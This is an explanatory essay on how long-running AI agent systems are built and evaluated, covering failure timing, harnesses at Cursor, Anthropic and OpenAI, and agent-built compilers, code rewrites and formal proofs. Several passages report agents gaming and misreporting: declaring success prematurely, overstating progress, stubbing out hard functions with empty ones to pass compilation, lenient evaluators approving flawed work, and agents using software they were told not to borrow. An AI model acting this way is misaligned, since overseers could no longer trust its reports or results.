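Success rates don't show when a run went wrong. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the fault usually arose early, and the failure typically became visible two-thirds of the run later. In a 100-hour run with the same proportions, the fault would arise after 18 hours and the failure would become visible 67 hours after that. Anyone who checked only the final output would find the failure long after the agent had started building on the mistake.

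In 34 runs, the fault arose while an agent was carrying out an action, and in 24 while it was planning or dividing up the work. In 13, it arose earlier, while the system was setting the goal, limits and permissions. Ten faults came from misreading or mishandling a result. Of the 95 faults, 71 affected the system's information about its task, such as its plan, evidence or notes. Only two initially had a direct effect on files, databases or other things outside the agents.

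This explains why restoring an earlier saved state would often not have been enough. Wang and colleagues concluded that other controls would have reached most of the faults:

- a separate judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored
- a written agreement at the start about what counts as success and what the agent may do
- a record of where each stored fact came from
- repeated checks of the agent's beliefs against the actual files, accounts or websites

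Wang and colleagues read records of failed runs to work out which controls could have caught each fault, but they didn't rerun the agents with those controls. A judge that can see the relevant evidence may still misread it, so the real benefit could be much smaller.

Some failures came from the harness. Of 58 runs of one system, 26 ended when the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge. The harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written. Better reasoning wouldn't fix this, but an ordinary program could detect the crash and block the answer.

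The runs in the two main groups were also short, with medians of 33 and 9 steps, and many were attempts to answer questions by searching the web. Only 38 of Claude's annotations were high-confidence. The proportions may therefore be very different in a week of programming, although Wang and colleagues cite a study of 1,794 programming runs in which the first error also tended to come early and its symptoms much later.

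An early error can make later ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total as new words arrived. The models didn't need outside knowledge or a plan of their own, but their accuracy per step still fell as the task went on. To test whether the errors were causing the decline, the researchers put wrong totals into the earlier conversation. The more errors a model's past answers contained, the more likely it was to get the next step wrong.

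Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that reasoned in writing before answering largely avoided it. Most leading models of late 2026 reason before answering, so the effect is probably weaker in them. That inference from the 2025 results applies best to arithmetic, where a model can ignore an old mistake by recalculating the total. To catch its mistake, the agent that thought it had messaged Alex Turner would have had to check the chat again instead of relying on its own account of what it had done.

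### Why the tests are both too easy and too hard

Controlled tests leave out much of what makes real work difficult. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear goals and criteria for success. In a workplace, people may disagree about what needs doing, change their minds halfway through, or argue afterwards about whether the work was good. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for some of this messiness, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in their paper succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of tasks that take people at least a minute. Those models are now old, so the figure is out of date. METR later found that success rates drop substantially when people judge the result as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score.

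Test environments also help the agent by resetting after each attempt. In a continuous run, the damage from a deleted database or a foolish message carries over into later tasks. An agent that finishes 90% of separate tasks may do much worse when its failures on the other 10% affect the work that follows. METR's horizons don't measure how much worse, because each task starts from a clean copy.

On the other hand, the agent can't ask anyone questions. An agent building the veterinary clinic's booking page might fail because it doesn't know which vet treats reptiles, even though the receptionist could tell it. METR's human testers also lack the background knowledge of someone already working on a project, so METR compares its tasks to work for a new hire or freelancer. An agent with access to a company's documents and staff could do better than its horizon suggests.

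Letting agents ask questions might even reduce the total human time they need. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time without help, and someone spends an hour checking each attempt. Each accepted result then takes an average of two hours of human time. If one ten-minute answer raises the success rate to 80%, each attempt takes 70 minutes of human time, but each accepted result takes only about 88 minutes. To measure this effect, researchers would have to give agents different amounts of help on the same tasks and record both the success rate and the time people spent.

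Even a much longer horizon than November's wouldn't show that an agent could run indefinitely. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow tenfold each year, from 40 hours in late 2026 to about 400 in late 2027 and 4,000, or two years of full-time work, in late 2028. An agent with a 4,000-hour horizon would still fail half of its 4,000-hour tasks and more of the longer ones. A success rate that stopped falling as tasks got longer would be better evidence, but in METR's results so far, every model succeeds less often on longer tasks.

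An agent doesn't always need a long horizon to run for a long time. One that answers separate booking requests could work for years with a horizon of an hour, as long as each request starts afresh and something catches its mistakes. The horizon matters most when later work depends on earlier work, as in a growing program or a research project.

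## How systems that run for days or weeks are built

To keep agents working on one project for a week, engineers build a harness that divides the project into pieces a model can finish, saves progress between pieces, and checks each piece before other pieces depend on it. The harness has to handle several common problems: the context window fills up, the agent loses track of its earlier work, it reports success too soon, it repeats old mistakes, and agents working in parallel interfere with each other's work.

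### Memory, handoffs and restarts

When a context window fills up, the remedy that takes the least computation is to replace the output of old commands with short placeholders. The harness can also summarise the session and carry on. A more drastic option is a reset, in which the agent starts a new session with an empty window and reads a handoff file it wrote in the previous session, describing the state of the work and the next steps.

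Nobody knows in advance which details a summary should keep. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that keeps a complete log outside both the context window and the harness. The agent can look up what a summary left out, and if the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. Agents may not look things up often, though. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with a way to retrieve deleted command output. The models rarely used it, and their accuracy didn't improve. Managing the context helped mainly by keeping runs from ending when the window overflowed, so it mattered most with small windows.

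Some models also behave worse as they approach their context limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would hurry to finish, a behavior Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Summaries alone didn't stop this, so the engineers used resets. The next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, didn't have the problem, so the resets were no longer needed.

After a reset, the agent depends on files. In *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Prabaker and Wilson (2026) describe a procedure that they and their colleagues at Anthropic have used. An initial agent turns the request into a list of features, each with steps for testing it and a mark showing whether it passes. It also creates a progress file and a script that starts the program. Later sessions work through the list one feature at a time, much as in the Ralph loop. Before changing anything, each session reads the progress file, starts the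 program and runs a quick test to make sure it still works. After building its feature, the session tries it in a browser. The feature must work there before the session commits the code (saves the change permanently) and marks the feature as passing.

*Self-Improving Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a notes file that every new session reads, so that agents don't repeat mistakes. The file might list an outdated part of the program and its replacement. Agents can add notes themselves, but a wrong note will mislead later sessions. The harness can also catch simple repetition. Fan and colleagues built one that sends the agent a reminder when it keeps making the same call.

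Some runs last for weeks because the agent spends most of the time waiting. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It waits two days for a manager to approve the price and three weeks for the goods to arrive. The harness records the result of each step so it can skip completed steps after a crash.

### Getting agents to finish

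Agents often stop before the work is done. *Autonomous Long-Running Coding Agents* (Saravia, 2026) proposes a loop outside the agent to fix this. A person writes down the desired result, the evidence that would prove it, and any limits. Whenever the agent stops, the loop checks the evidence and sends the agent back to work if something is missing. Saravia recommends automatic tests wherever they can check the result, and a second agent to judge looser criteria, such as whether a page matches its intended design. Even with these controls, agents take shortcuts and overestimate how much they have finished.

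OpenAI's best-known example is a 25-hour run that Choi (2026) describes in *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*. Choi gave the company's programming agent, running on GPT-5.3-Codex, an empty project and asked for a design tool. Four files guided the agent: a specification, a plan divided into milestones, a set of working rules and a status log. After each milestone, the agent ran tests and other checks and had to fix any failure before moving on. It used about 13 million tokens and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. The tool had layers, comments and live collaboration, but Choi called it "not perfect or production-ready". Choi doesn't say how long the preparation or the final inspection took.

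### Cursor's attempts to coordinate agents

One agent can take a very long time to build a large program, so Cursor tried using hundreds. Wilson Lin, an engineer there, described the experiments in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) and *Towards self-driving codebases* (February 2026). The agents' main project was a web browser.

Lin started with a single agent, which wrote a plan and received repeated messages to keep going. It lost track of the work, announced success far too early and got stuck on complicated details. Running separate agents on different parts of the plan produced code faster, but the code wasn't much better because the agents couldn't communicate.

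Next, Cursor gave agents equal status and a shared file in which to claim tasks. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so two agents couldn't claim the same task. Agents held the lock for too long, failed to release it or changed the file without it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. Cursor then replaced the lock with a rule that an update fails if the file has changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the time agents spent waiting, but they still chose small, safe changes, and none took on the hard parts.

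Cursor therefore introduced roles. A planner wrote the plan, an executor made sure it got done, workers carried out tasks, and a judge decided whether another round was necessary. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round had to wait for the slowest worker, and the plan couldn't change halfway through. When Cursor gave the planning to the executor and removed the judge, the executor had too many jobs. It paused at random, did the workers' tasks itself and claimed to have finished when it hadn't.

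In Cursor's final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project but writes no code. It can assign part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the code and sends back a report, including any possible problems or unexpected findings. Planners keep receiving these reports even when their work seems done, so they can revise their plans. Cursor removed the integrator, an agent that checked every change before it was added to the shared code, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it. In January, Lin described a judge at the end of each cycle, but by February the final design had none.

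### The browser and its critics

The longest browser run lasted about a week. Lin told Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that around 2,000 agents were working at the peak. The agents wrote over a million lines of code. In a demonstration, the browser loaded GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN slowly but well enough to use. JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive, didn't work because an agent had switched it off while others were still building it. Agents had also used existing software for some parts that Lin wanted them to write. Another Cursor engineer, Jonas Nelle, told Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today".

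Cursor let agents commit code with small errors because, when it had required every commit to be perfect, a single typo could halt the whole system as many agents tried to fix it at once. Lin says the error rate stayed small and constant, which is what the repair model predicts when repairs keep up with new errors, but gives no figures for the rate. Lin also suggests having an agent clean up the code before any release.

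Two days after the January announcement, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the code wouldn't compile into a working program. None of the latest 100 commits compiled cleanly either, and Cursor hadn't pointed to a version that did. Lin, posting as wilsonzlin, replied that the harness sometimes leaves the code incomplete but eventually gets it working, and added a newer version that fixed the problem. Other commenters asked whether agents or people had made the repairs, which was unclear from the names on the commits. Any repairs by people would count as human input.

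Some faults don't stop a program from compiling. A commenter with expertise in browsers, polyglotfacto, objected that the code for updating the screen was based on a misreading of the web standards, and that turning those standards into a program "requires human judgement". In a reply to Lin (wilsonzlin), polyglotfacto proposed that experts set the design and agents only add features that follow it. Lin had also found that an early version's design was unfit to grow into a full browser, but blamed the instructions. Either way, the agents had built on a bad design without noticing.

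The critic embedding-shapes then built a simpler browser by directing one agent for three days, as Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*. It had 20,000 lines of code and could display ordinary pages without any outside Rust packages. The two browsers were built for different purposes, so they aren't directly comparable. But the result shows that lines of code are a poor measure of useful output, and that a few days of human guidance can replace a very large amount of agent work.

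### What people decided between runs

Nobody could steer a Cursor run once it had started, and Lin could only stop it. Before the run, people supplied the instructions, the web standards and reference images for comparison, and they designed the harness by reading logs of earlier failures.

Lin also rewrote the instructions between runs. Agents told to implement the standards had spent their time on obscure features, so Lin made later instructions more specific. Lin had assumed the browser should be reasonably fast, but agents took speed seriously only after they got explicit instructions and time limits. The instructions for a later run listed software the agents weren't allowed to borrow. During that run, the agents also reorganised the code and left it badly broken, but got it working again within a few days. This is good evidence that they could repair a lot by themselves.

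The week without human intervention was therefore part of a longer project in which a person repeatedly reviewed the results and redirected the agents. Lin told Willison that the research project took about three weeks. Some of that time went into a harness that Cursor could reuse, so not all of it should be counted as work on the browser.

### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), by the engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran, describes a system that builds a whole application from a request of one to four sentences. A planner expands the request into a specification but leaves out most technical details, because a mistake in them could spread through all the later work. A generator then writes the code one feature at a time. Before starting each feature, the generator agrees in writing with an evaluator on what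 would count as finished. For one level editor, they agreed on 27 criteria. The evaluator then clicks through the program in a browser as a user would and grades it. If any grade is too low, the generator has to try again.

The evaluator is separate because agents tend to praise their own work. But the first evaluators were lenient too, finding real problems and then justifying approval anyway. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read the logs, looked for judgments that seemed wrong, and changed the evaluator's instructions. For visual design, Rajasekaran also wrote four grading criteria and gave the evaluator examples with detailed scores. These built human taste into the harness before the run, so it could influence many runs.

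Rajasekaran compared the harness with a single agent by asking each to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent produced a convincing screen, but the characters didn't respond to the controls. The harness produced a game that worked, although one level had a wall too high to jump over. Prabaker and Wilson put the harness run at about six hours and $200, and Anthropic says it cost over 20 times as much as the single agent. With only one run of each, we can't tell how often the extra money would make the difference.

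When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Rajasekaran removed parts of the harness one at a time. The generator no longer needed the work divided into features, and could build for over two hours in one stretch. The evaluator only had to run at the end of the build. It was still useful for projects near the limit of the model's ability, but a waste of money for easier ones. Rajasekaran kept the planner because the generator built a less complete application without it.

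The simplified harness built a music-production program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the recording button didn't record. But Claude can't hear, and the people who listened to the music thought it was poor.

Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a more controlled experiment. An explicit plan helped weaker models complete more tasks, but for stronger models it mainly reduced the cost. A better model can therefore make part of a harness unnecessary. People may still be needed, though, because engineers tend to move on to harder projects.

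### Whether total human time falls

These designs move human input from the middle of a run to its start and end. In Cursor's commercial version, described in *Introducing Long-running Agents*, the agent proposes a plan and waits before starting. It then produces much larger batches of code, according to Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview*, and someone usually has to review them.

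For a single project, this may not save time. Suppose the veterinary clinic's staff would spend 12 hours guiding an agent through the booking page. If they instead spend 8 hours on a specification and tests and 6 hours checking the result, the total is 14 hours. They are interrupted less, but their human input per output has gone up.

The time savings come from reusing the specification. If four more clinics each need an hour to adapt it and 6 hours to check their page, the five clinics need 42 hours of work, or 8.4 hours each. With hundreds of clinics, the average approaches 7 hours, 6 of them for checking. To reduce it much further, the clinics would need a faster way to decide whether the page is good enough.

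Checking only at the end can also make mistakes harder to correct, because the agent has built more on each one. Cursor, Anthropic and OpenAI don't report the human hours spent before and after these runs, so it's unclear whether the total fell.

### Specifications and tests written by agents

Anthropic's planner shows that an agent can write a usable specification from one sentence. This works well when many results would be acceptable. The planner could choose almost any sensible features for a game maker, but it can't work out which vet at a particular clinic treats reptiles. If it guesses wrong, the software will pass tests based on the specification despite the mistake.

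Agents can also carry their mistakes from code into tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write programs and kept some that were faulty. Tests the models wrote before the code caught 25% of the faults, while tests written after the faulty code caught about 14%. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help. The researchers excluded the easiest faults and mostly used small or older models, so the leading models of late 2026 may catch many more. Still, it seems wise to have agents write tests before the code, preferably in a separate session without access to the code. That won't help if the agent misunderstands the request in the same way in both sessions.

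A separate judge has its own biases. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that models were more likely to overrate code written by models than code written by people. Of the cases where judges wrongly approved code, 37% involved faulty behaviour they had missed, and 32% came from not knowing enough about the surrounding program. Showing the judge more of the program might prevent some of the errors caused by missing context.

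Human approval isn't a perfect safeguard either. The title of *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) gives its main finding. An assertion is the part of a test that states the expected result. If programmers approve bad assertions before a long run, the agent may spend days writing code to satisfy them.

### Newer designs

Cursor later rebuilt its system. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes giving agents the 835-page manual for SQLite, a widely used database program, and asking them to recreate the program without its source code, its tests or the internet. Cursor graded the results with a hidden test suite of millions of queries. After four hours, the new system passed 73% to 85% of the suite, depending on the models, compared with 11% to 77% for the old one. Every version of the new system eventually passed the whole suite.

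The difference was especially large with the model Grok 4.5. A merge conflict occurs when two agents' changes can't be combined automatically.

| Grok 4.5 rebuilding SQLite | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | more than 70,000 | fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54 | 9 |

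People had to pause the old system less than two hours in, while conflicts were still accelerating. So a stable error rate in the browser run doesn't mean that a similar harness will be stable with a different model and project.

In the new system, planners record their decisions in shared documents, and a neutral agent resolves conflicts. Several reviewers check the work: some see everything the worker did, others see only the code, and some run on different models. This should make them less likely to make the same mistakes, and Lin suspects it contributed a lot to the quality, but Cursor hasn't published a test of the reviewers alone. Agents also maintain a "Field Guide" of surprising discoveries that every new agent reads. The guide could replace some of the corrections Lin used to make between runs.

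Coordination is still difficult outside Cursor's system. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) studies changes from separate agents that merge cleanly but break the program when combined. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), agents unaware of each other's work succeeded on 51% to 54% of tasks with complementary changes, while a single agent using Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 86%. The separate agents' success rate was 10% to 16% when their changes contradicted each other. Adding agents can therefore create work for whoever has to resolve conflicts between their changes.

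The SQLite agents needed no guidance during the run, but people had written an unusually complete specification beforehand, and Cursor's staff checked the code for cheating afterwards. Lin concluded that "the right description of intent" was the scarce ingredient.

Agents in Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026) keep thinking between messages about whatever they decide is interesting, whereas most harnesses wait for a request or wake the agent on a schedule. Headlong agents have no checklist unless they write one. This comes closer than Cursor's system to running without guidance. The institute says that groups find the agents engaging, but that doesn't show that the agents choose useful work, which was also unclear in Szeider's experiment.

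### Which runs get published

Companies choose which long runs to write about, and they seldom say how many others failed. If a company attempts a project 20 times, each with a 10% chance of success, it has an 88% chance of getting at least one success to publish. Readers who see only the successes could easily think the system is reliable.

Cursor was more open than most about its failures, but its comparison was still selective. Lin wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model went into "runaway spirals" and there was no time to adjust its instructions, so Cursor used GPT-5.5 instead. That was reasonable for comparing two harnesses, but it left little evidence of how well the new system works with an unfamiliar model. The SQLite code that Cursor published came from a run that used only Opus 4.8, and Cursor had graded that run only informally.

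The software trainer Gorman (2026), in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, argues that long runs often fail without anyone noticing, because the agent makes a mistake, reports success and continues, and its owner doesn't check closely enough. Gorman says there is no corroborated case of reliable long-running autonomy. His claim that Cursor's browser didn't work is too strong, since Willison saw it load real pages. But he is right that one successful run is weak evidence of reliability. A company could provide much better evidence by announcing a set of projects in advance, then publishing every result along with the human hours spent before, during and after each run.

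## Long runs whose results a machine can check

Selective publication matters less when a program can check the result. A company may not mention nineteen failed attempts at a proof, but if a reliable proof checker accepts the twentieth, the proof is correct. During 2026, agents finished several very large software and mathematics projects with checkable results, probably with less human input per unit of output than any other long runs so far. People still chose the goals, and earlier human work supplied most of the tests, programs and theory that guided the agents.

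### A compiler from scratch

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes a project at Anthropic in which 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. Each agent ran in an endless loop much like the Ralph loop, and no agent was in charge. When an agent finished a task, its loop started a new session, and the agent usually picked the next most obvious problem. In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler could build Linux for three kinds of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including one from GCC, a widely used open-source compiler.

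Carlini's statement that the agents worked "without active human intervention" describes the individual sessions better than the whole project. Carlini chose the goal, outlined the design and put most of the effort into tests and feedback. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini set up stricter automatic checks on every change. The agents also got stuck on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini wrote a new test in which GCC compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler handled the rest. If the kernel then failed, the fault was somewhere in the files the agents' compiler had handled, so each agent could look for a different bug.

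Progress eventually stalled. The agents couldn't make one part of the code that starts Linux on x86 processors small enough, so their compiler uses GCC for that part. Carlini tried hard to remove this and other limitations, but fixes and new features often broke something else. The project seems to have come close to the point in the repair model where each repair causes about one new error. A newer AI model might get further, since the earlier Opus 4.5 hadn't been able to compile any large project.

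### Two programs moved to another language

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives a fuller record of what one person did during a run. Sumner created Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, in the language Zig and wanted to move it to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Sumner used an early version of Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025.

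Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448, with about 64 agents working at once at peak. For each change, one agent wrote the code, at least two others reviewed it for faults, and another applied their suggestions. The reviewers saw the change but not the first agent's reasoning.

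The first complete translation failed to compile, with about 16,000 errors, which the agents used as their task list. Once the code ran, they worked from the list of failing tests. In two days, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23, and by the eleventh day every test passed on all six platforms. This fits the repair model, in which errors that show up need little human help to fix.

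Sumner monitored the agents on most days and tried to correct their instructions instead of the code. For example, agents told to get the code to compile had replaced difficult functions with empty ones and written long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the behaviour stopped across the whole program within a few hours. A person had to notice the problem, because code with empty functions still compiles.

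Sumner checked that the tests were really running and tried some commands by hand before accepting the new version into the main code. The team has since run 11 rounds of automated security review on it.

GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust more gradually. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests (batches of proposed changes). GitHub used automated tests and human review, and kept releasing new versions throughout. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) says a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". According to GitHub's release notes (2026), Copilot's command-line tool was running on the Rust version by late August, but its terminal interface was still in TypeScript.

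*GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) notes that headlines credited the project to one engineer and $120,000 of tokens. The headlines left out the reviewers. If the 128 pull requests contained all 800,000 lines, they averaged 6,250 lines each. At 500 lines an hour, reading everything once would take 1,600 hours, or 40 working weeks. Either people spent much more time on the project than the headlines suggest, or they relied on tests instead of reading much of the code.

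### Two proofs

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, but nobody had formalised it, that is, written out every step so that a computer could check it. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalised it in 11 days using Lean, a programming language whose software rejects proofs with invalid steps.

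People wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. During the run, the researcher Tianyi Peng occasionally told the agents what to prioritise. Anthropic says several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that records which theorems depend on which others, so agents can see what to prove next. Peng and three colleagues built it, according to DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University. Building the platform and recognising that the earlier set-up had failed were human contributions made before the 11-day run.

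The agents made many mistakes. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma (a lemma is a smaller statement meant to help prove a larger one), but another agent found a counterexample before anyone tried to use the lemma. A false lemma can waste a lot of work, but it can't make the final theorem wrong, because Lean won't accept a proof of it. So q, the share of errors that go undetected, is close to zero for errors that would make the final result wrong. After the run, the team recompiled the whole proof and used separate software to confirm that it proved the intended statement.

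OpenAI's staff gave more guidance during their run. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speed. This is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says staff set groups of agents to work on all the unsolved prize problems and a few others. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others that it can break down.

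Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. After seeing this result, the staff decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other prize problems and gave them the result. They also switched the agents to a newer version of the model and used OpenAI's Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. Eighty-eight hours after the project began, a group of about 10,000 agents found that the flow can break down. Formalising and checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours.

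Quanta Magazine describes these agents as both autonomous and directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, which seems fair. Mathematicians outside OpenAI also contributed, though they dispute how much. Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa first developed the approach, and that Tristan Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of adopting it after hearing of his progress with Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen their work. We don't know whether the agents would have succeeded if the staff had not decided to concentrate on one problem. About 130 billion of the roughly 300 billion tokens that the agents wrote across all the problems went into this one. OpenAI put the cost of solving it in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

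### How little human time the runs needed

| Project | Output | Running time | Human time | Checker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C compiler | 100,000 lines | 2 weeks | Unknown | Test suites and GCC |
| Bun | 535,496 lines of Zig translated into Rust | 11 days | 3 hours of preparation; monitoring time unknown | Bun's existing tests |
| GitHub Copilot | More than 800,000 lines of Rust | Unknown; the project took about 14.5 weeks | Unknown | Automated tests and human reviewers |
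| Fermat's Last Theorem | 29,511 theorems in 13 million lines | 11 days | Unknown | Lean |
| Navier–Stokes | A proof and its Lean version | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean | Unknown | Lean |

Only Bun's figures allow even a rough estimate of human input per output. Sumner thinks the rewrite would have taken three engineers about a year, or roughly 6,000 hours of work in total. If Sumner worked 12 hours on each of the 11 days, the total is 135 hours, including the three hours of preparation. That is less than a minute and a half of human time for each hour the engineers would have worked.

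The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because nobody tried the rewrite by hand and Sumner works for the company that sells the model. It also leaves out the work done after the new version went into the main code and the years people spent writing the tests. But even at three minutes per hour, the ratio would be very low. The rewrite probably didn't save the team time overall, since Sumner says they would never have attempted it by hand.

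### How tests store human decisions

Bun's agents rarely had to ask what the program should do, because people had already decided. The old code specified Bun's behaviour in almost every situation, and the tests covered much of it. People made each judgment once, and the computer could then apply it as often as the agents needed. On one platform, a full run of the tests makes about 1.39 million comparisons between actual and expected results. At ten seconds each, a person would need about 3,850 hours to make them, or nearly two years of full-time work. The project ran at least some of the tests in 135 separate builds.

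The compiler project had similar advantages. Other people had written its test suites, and Carlini could use GCC to find out whether a fault came from the new compiler. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents followed a published version of Wiles's argument and built on Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that people had formalised. They also adapted 106 files from two earlier projects on the same theorem.

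The Navier–Stokes agents had the least existing work to copy. They had a precise question and could consult a stored copy of the internet and earlier research on related problems, but they had no published proof to follow. Their run is therefore the best evidence here that agents can discover something new when people supply an exact goal and a reliable way to check the answer.

Whether to count this earlier work depends on the question. A company deciding whether to rewrite a program cares mainly about the additional human time, so it can ignore the work that went into existing tests. But we have to count that work when asking whether agents could do without people, because agents would eventually need new tests. If Bun's users wanted a feature that no similar tool has, the old code and tests wouldn't specify how it should behave. Someone would have to decide, even if an agent then wrote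 the tests.

Like METR's test tasks, these projects were also unusually forgiving, because the agents could usually undo a mistake before it affected anyone and their goal stayed the same. Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't change while agents work on it, whereas a business may have to change its plans when a supplier closes or a competitor cuts its prices.

### What the checks missed

Bun passed every test, but the rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked before and now didn't. The team has fixed them all. In one case, the Zig version had ignored a leftover byte at the end of certain text files, but the Rust version crashed. The old code handled the byte correctly, but evidently no test checked that. Nineteen regressions is few for half a million lines, though there may be others that no one has found yet.

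Proof checkers can themselves have bugs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes one that let Lean accept a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. The bug arose because Lean's fast method of evaluating code gave a different answer from the ordinary method. Developers fixed the most serious part within about three hours of the report and the rest within five days. Anthropic's proof didn't use the fast method, which requires an extra axiom that the team's checks would have rejected. But anyone who relies on a checker for years also relies on people to maintain it, unless agents can take over that work.

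A correct result can still be hard to use. Two weeks after the Fermat run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare the proof with a human-written formalisation in progress at Imperial College London. Claude called its own proof "not readable as mathematics". About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Updating Lean and Mathlib meant repairing 5,672 files individually. Claude concluded that Mathlib couldn't accept the proof as it stood, although people could use parts of it as a reference for new contributions.

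Kevin Buzzard leads the Imperial project, which has funding until 2029. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. Mathematicians already knew that the theorem was true. Formalising it was partly meant to produce general definitions and theorems that others could reuse, and Lean doesn't check whether they are reusable.

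The C compiler has a similar weakness. Its tests measured whether programs ran correctly, but the programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Chris Lattner, who created several widely used compilers and programming languages, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. According to Willison's summary of the review in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Lattner thinks automating the writing of code makes design and stewardship more important.

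Bun's new code is easier to maintain, largely because the agents preserved a structure that people had designed. They translated the old code so closely that anyone who understood the Zig version can follow the Rust one, and Sumner says the team finds the two very similar. Claude Code has used the new version since June, and hardly anyone noticed the change.

### When there is nothing left to fix

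All five projects had an end point. Once every test passes or Lean accepts the theorem, the checker gives the agent no further guidance. The agent can look for ways to make the code faster or tidier, but someone has to decide whether those improvements are worth having. So none of these runs shows that agents can do useful work indefinitely.

The closest thing to a permanent run began after Bun's rewrite. A program called a fuzzer now feeds unusual inputs to Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, 24 hours a day. When it finds a bug, it sends the details to Claude, which reproduces the problem and proposes a fix for people to review, so nobody has to choose the next task. By July, the fuzzer had run the parsers 100 billion times, but this had led to only about 15 proposed fixes. If each took half an hour to review, people would have spent under eight hours on them. The process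 can continue for as long as Bun exists, but it will only produce repairs, and there may be fewer of them as the code improves.

Formalising mathematics offers a much larger supply of work. In principle, agents could spend years formalising one published theorem after another, with Lean checking each proof. Anthropic says a few researchers with three ordinary paid subscriptions had agents formalise another famous result, Vinogradov's three primes theorem, in three days.

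Someone would still have to check that each formal statement means what the original paper says. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement uses only whole numbers and basic arithmetic. Many other theorems depend on long chains of definitions, and a small mistake in one definition can turn a deep result into a trivial or different one. The Fermat proof contains versions of several major theorems that cover only the cases it needed, and Anthropic quotes a warning from the project's documentation against citing any of them as the general theorem. A second agent could compare the statements with the papers, but Lean can't check whether that agent has understood them correctly.

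## Trials of agents left to run businesses and open-ended projects

Running a shop has no natural end. The owner has to keep deciding what to sell and what to charge as suppliers, customers and competitors respond to those decisions. Several groups have therefore used small businesses to test how agents cope with open-ended work. Most of the agents have lost money or earned nothing when dealing with real customers, though newer ones seldom break down as completely as those of early 2025.

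### Vending-Bench

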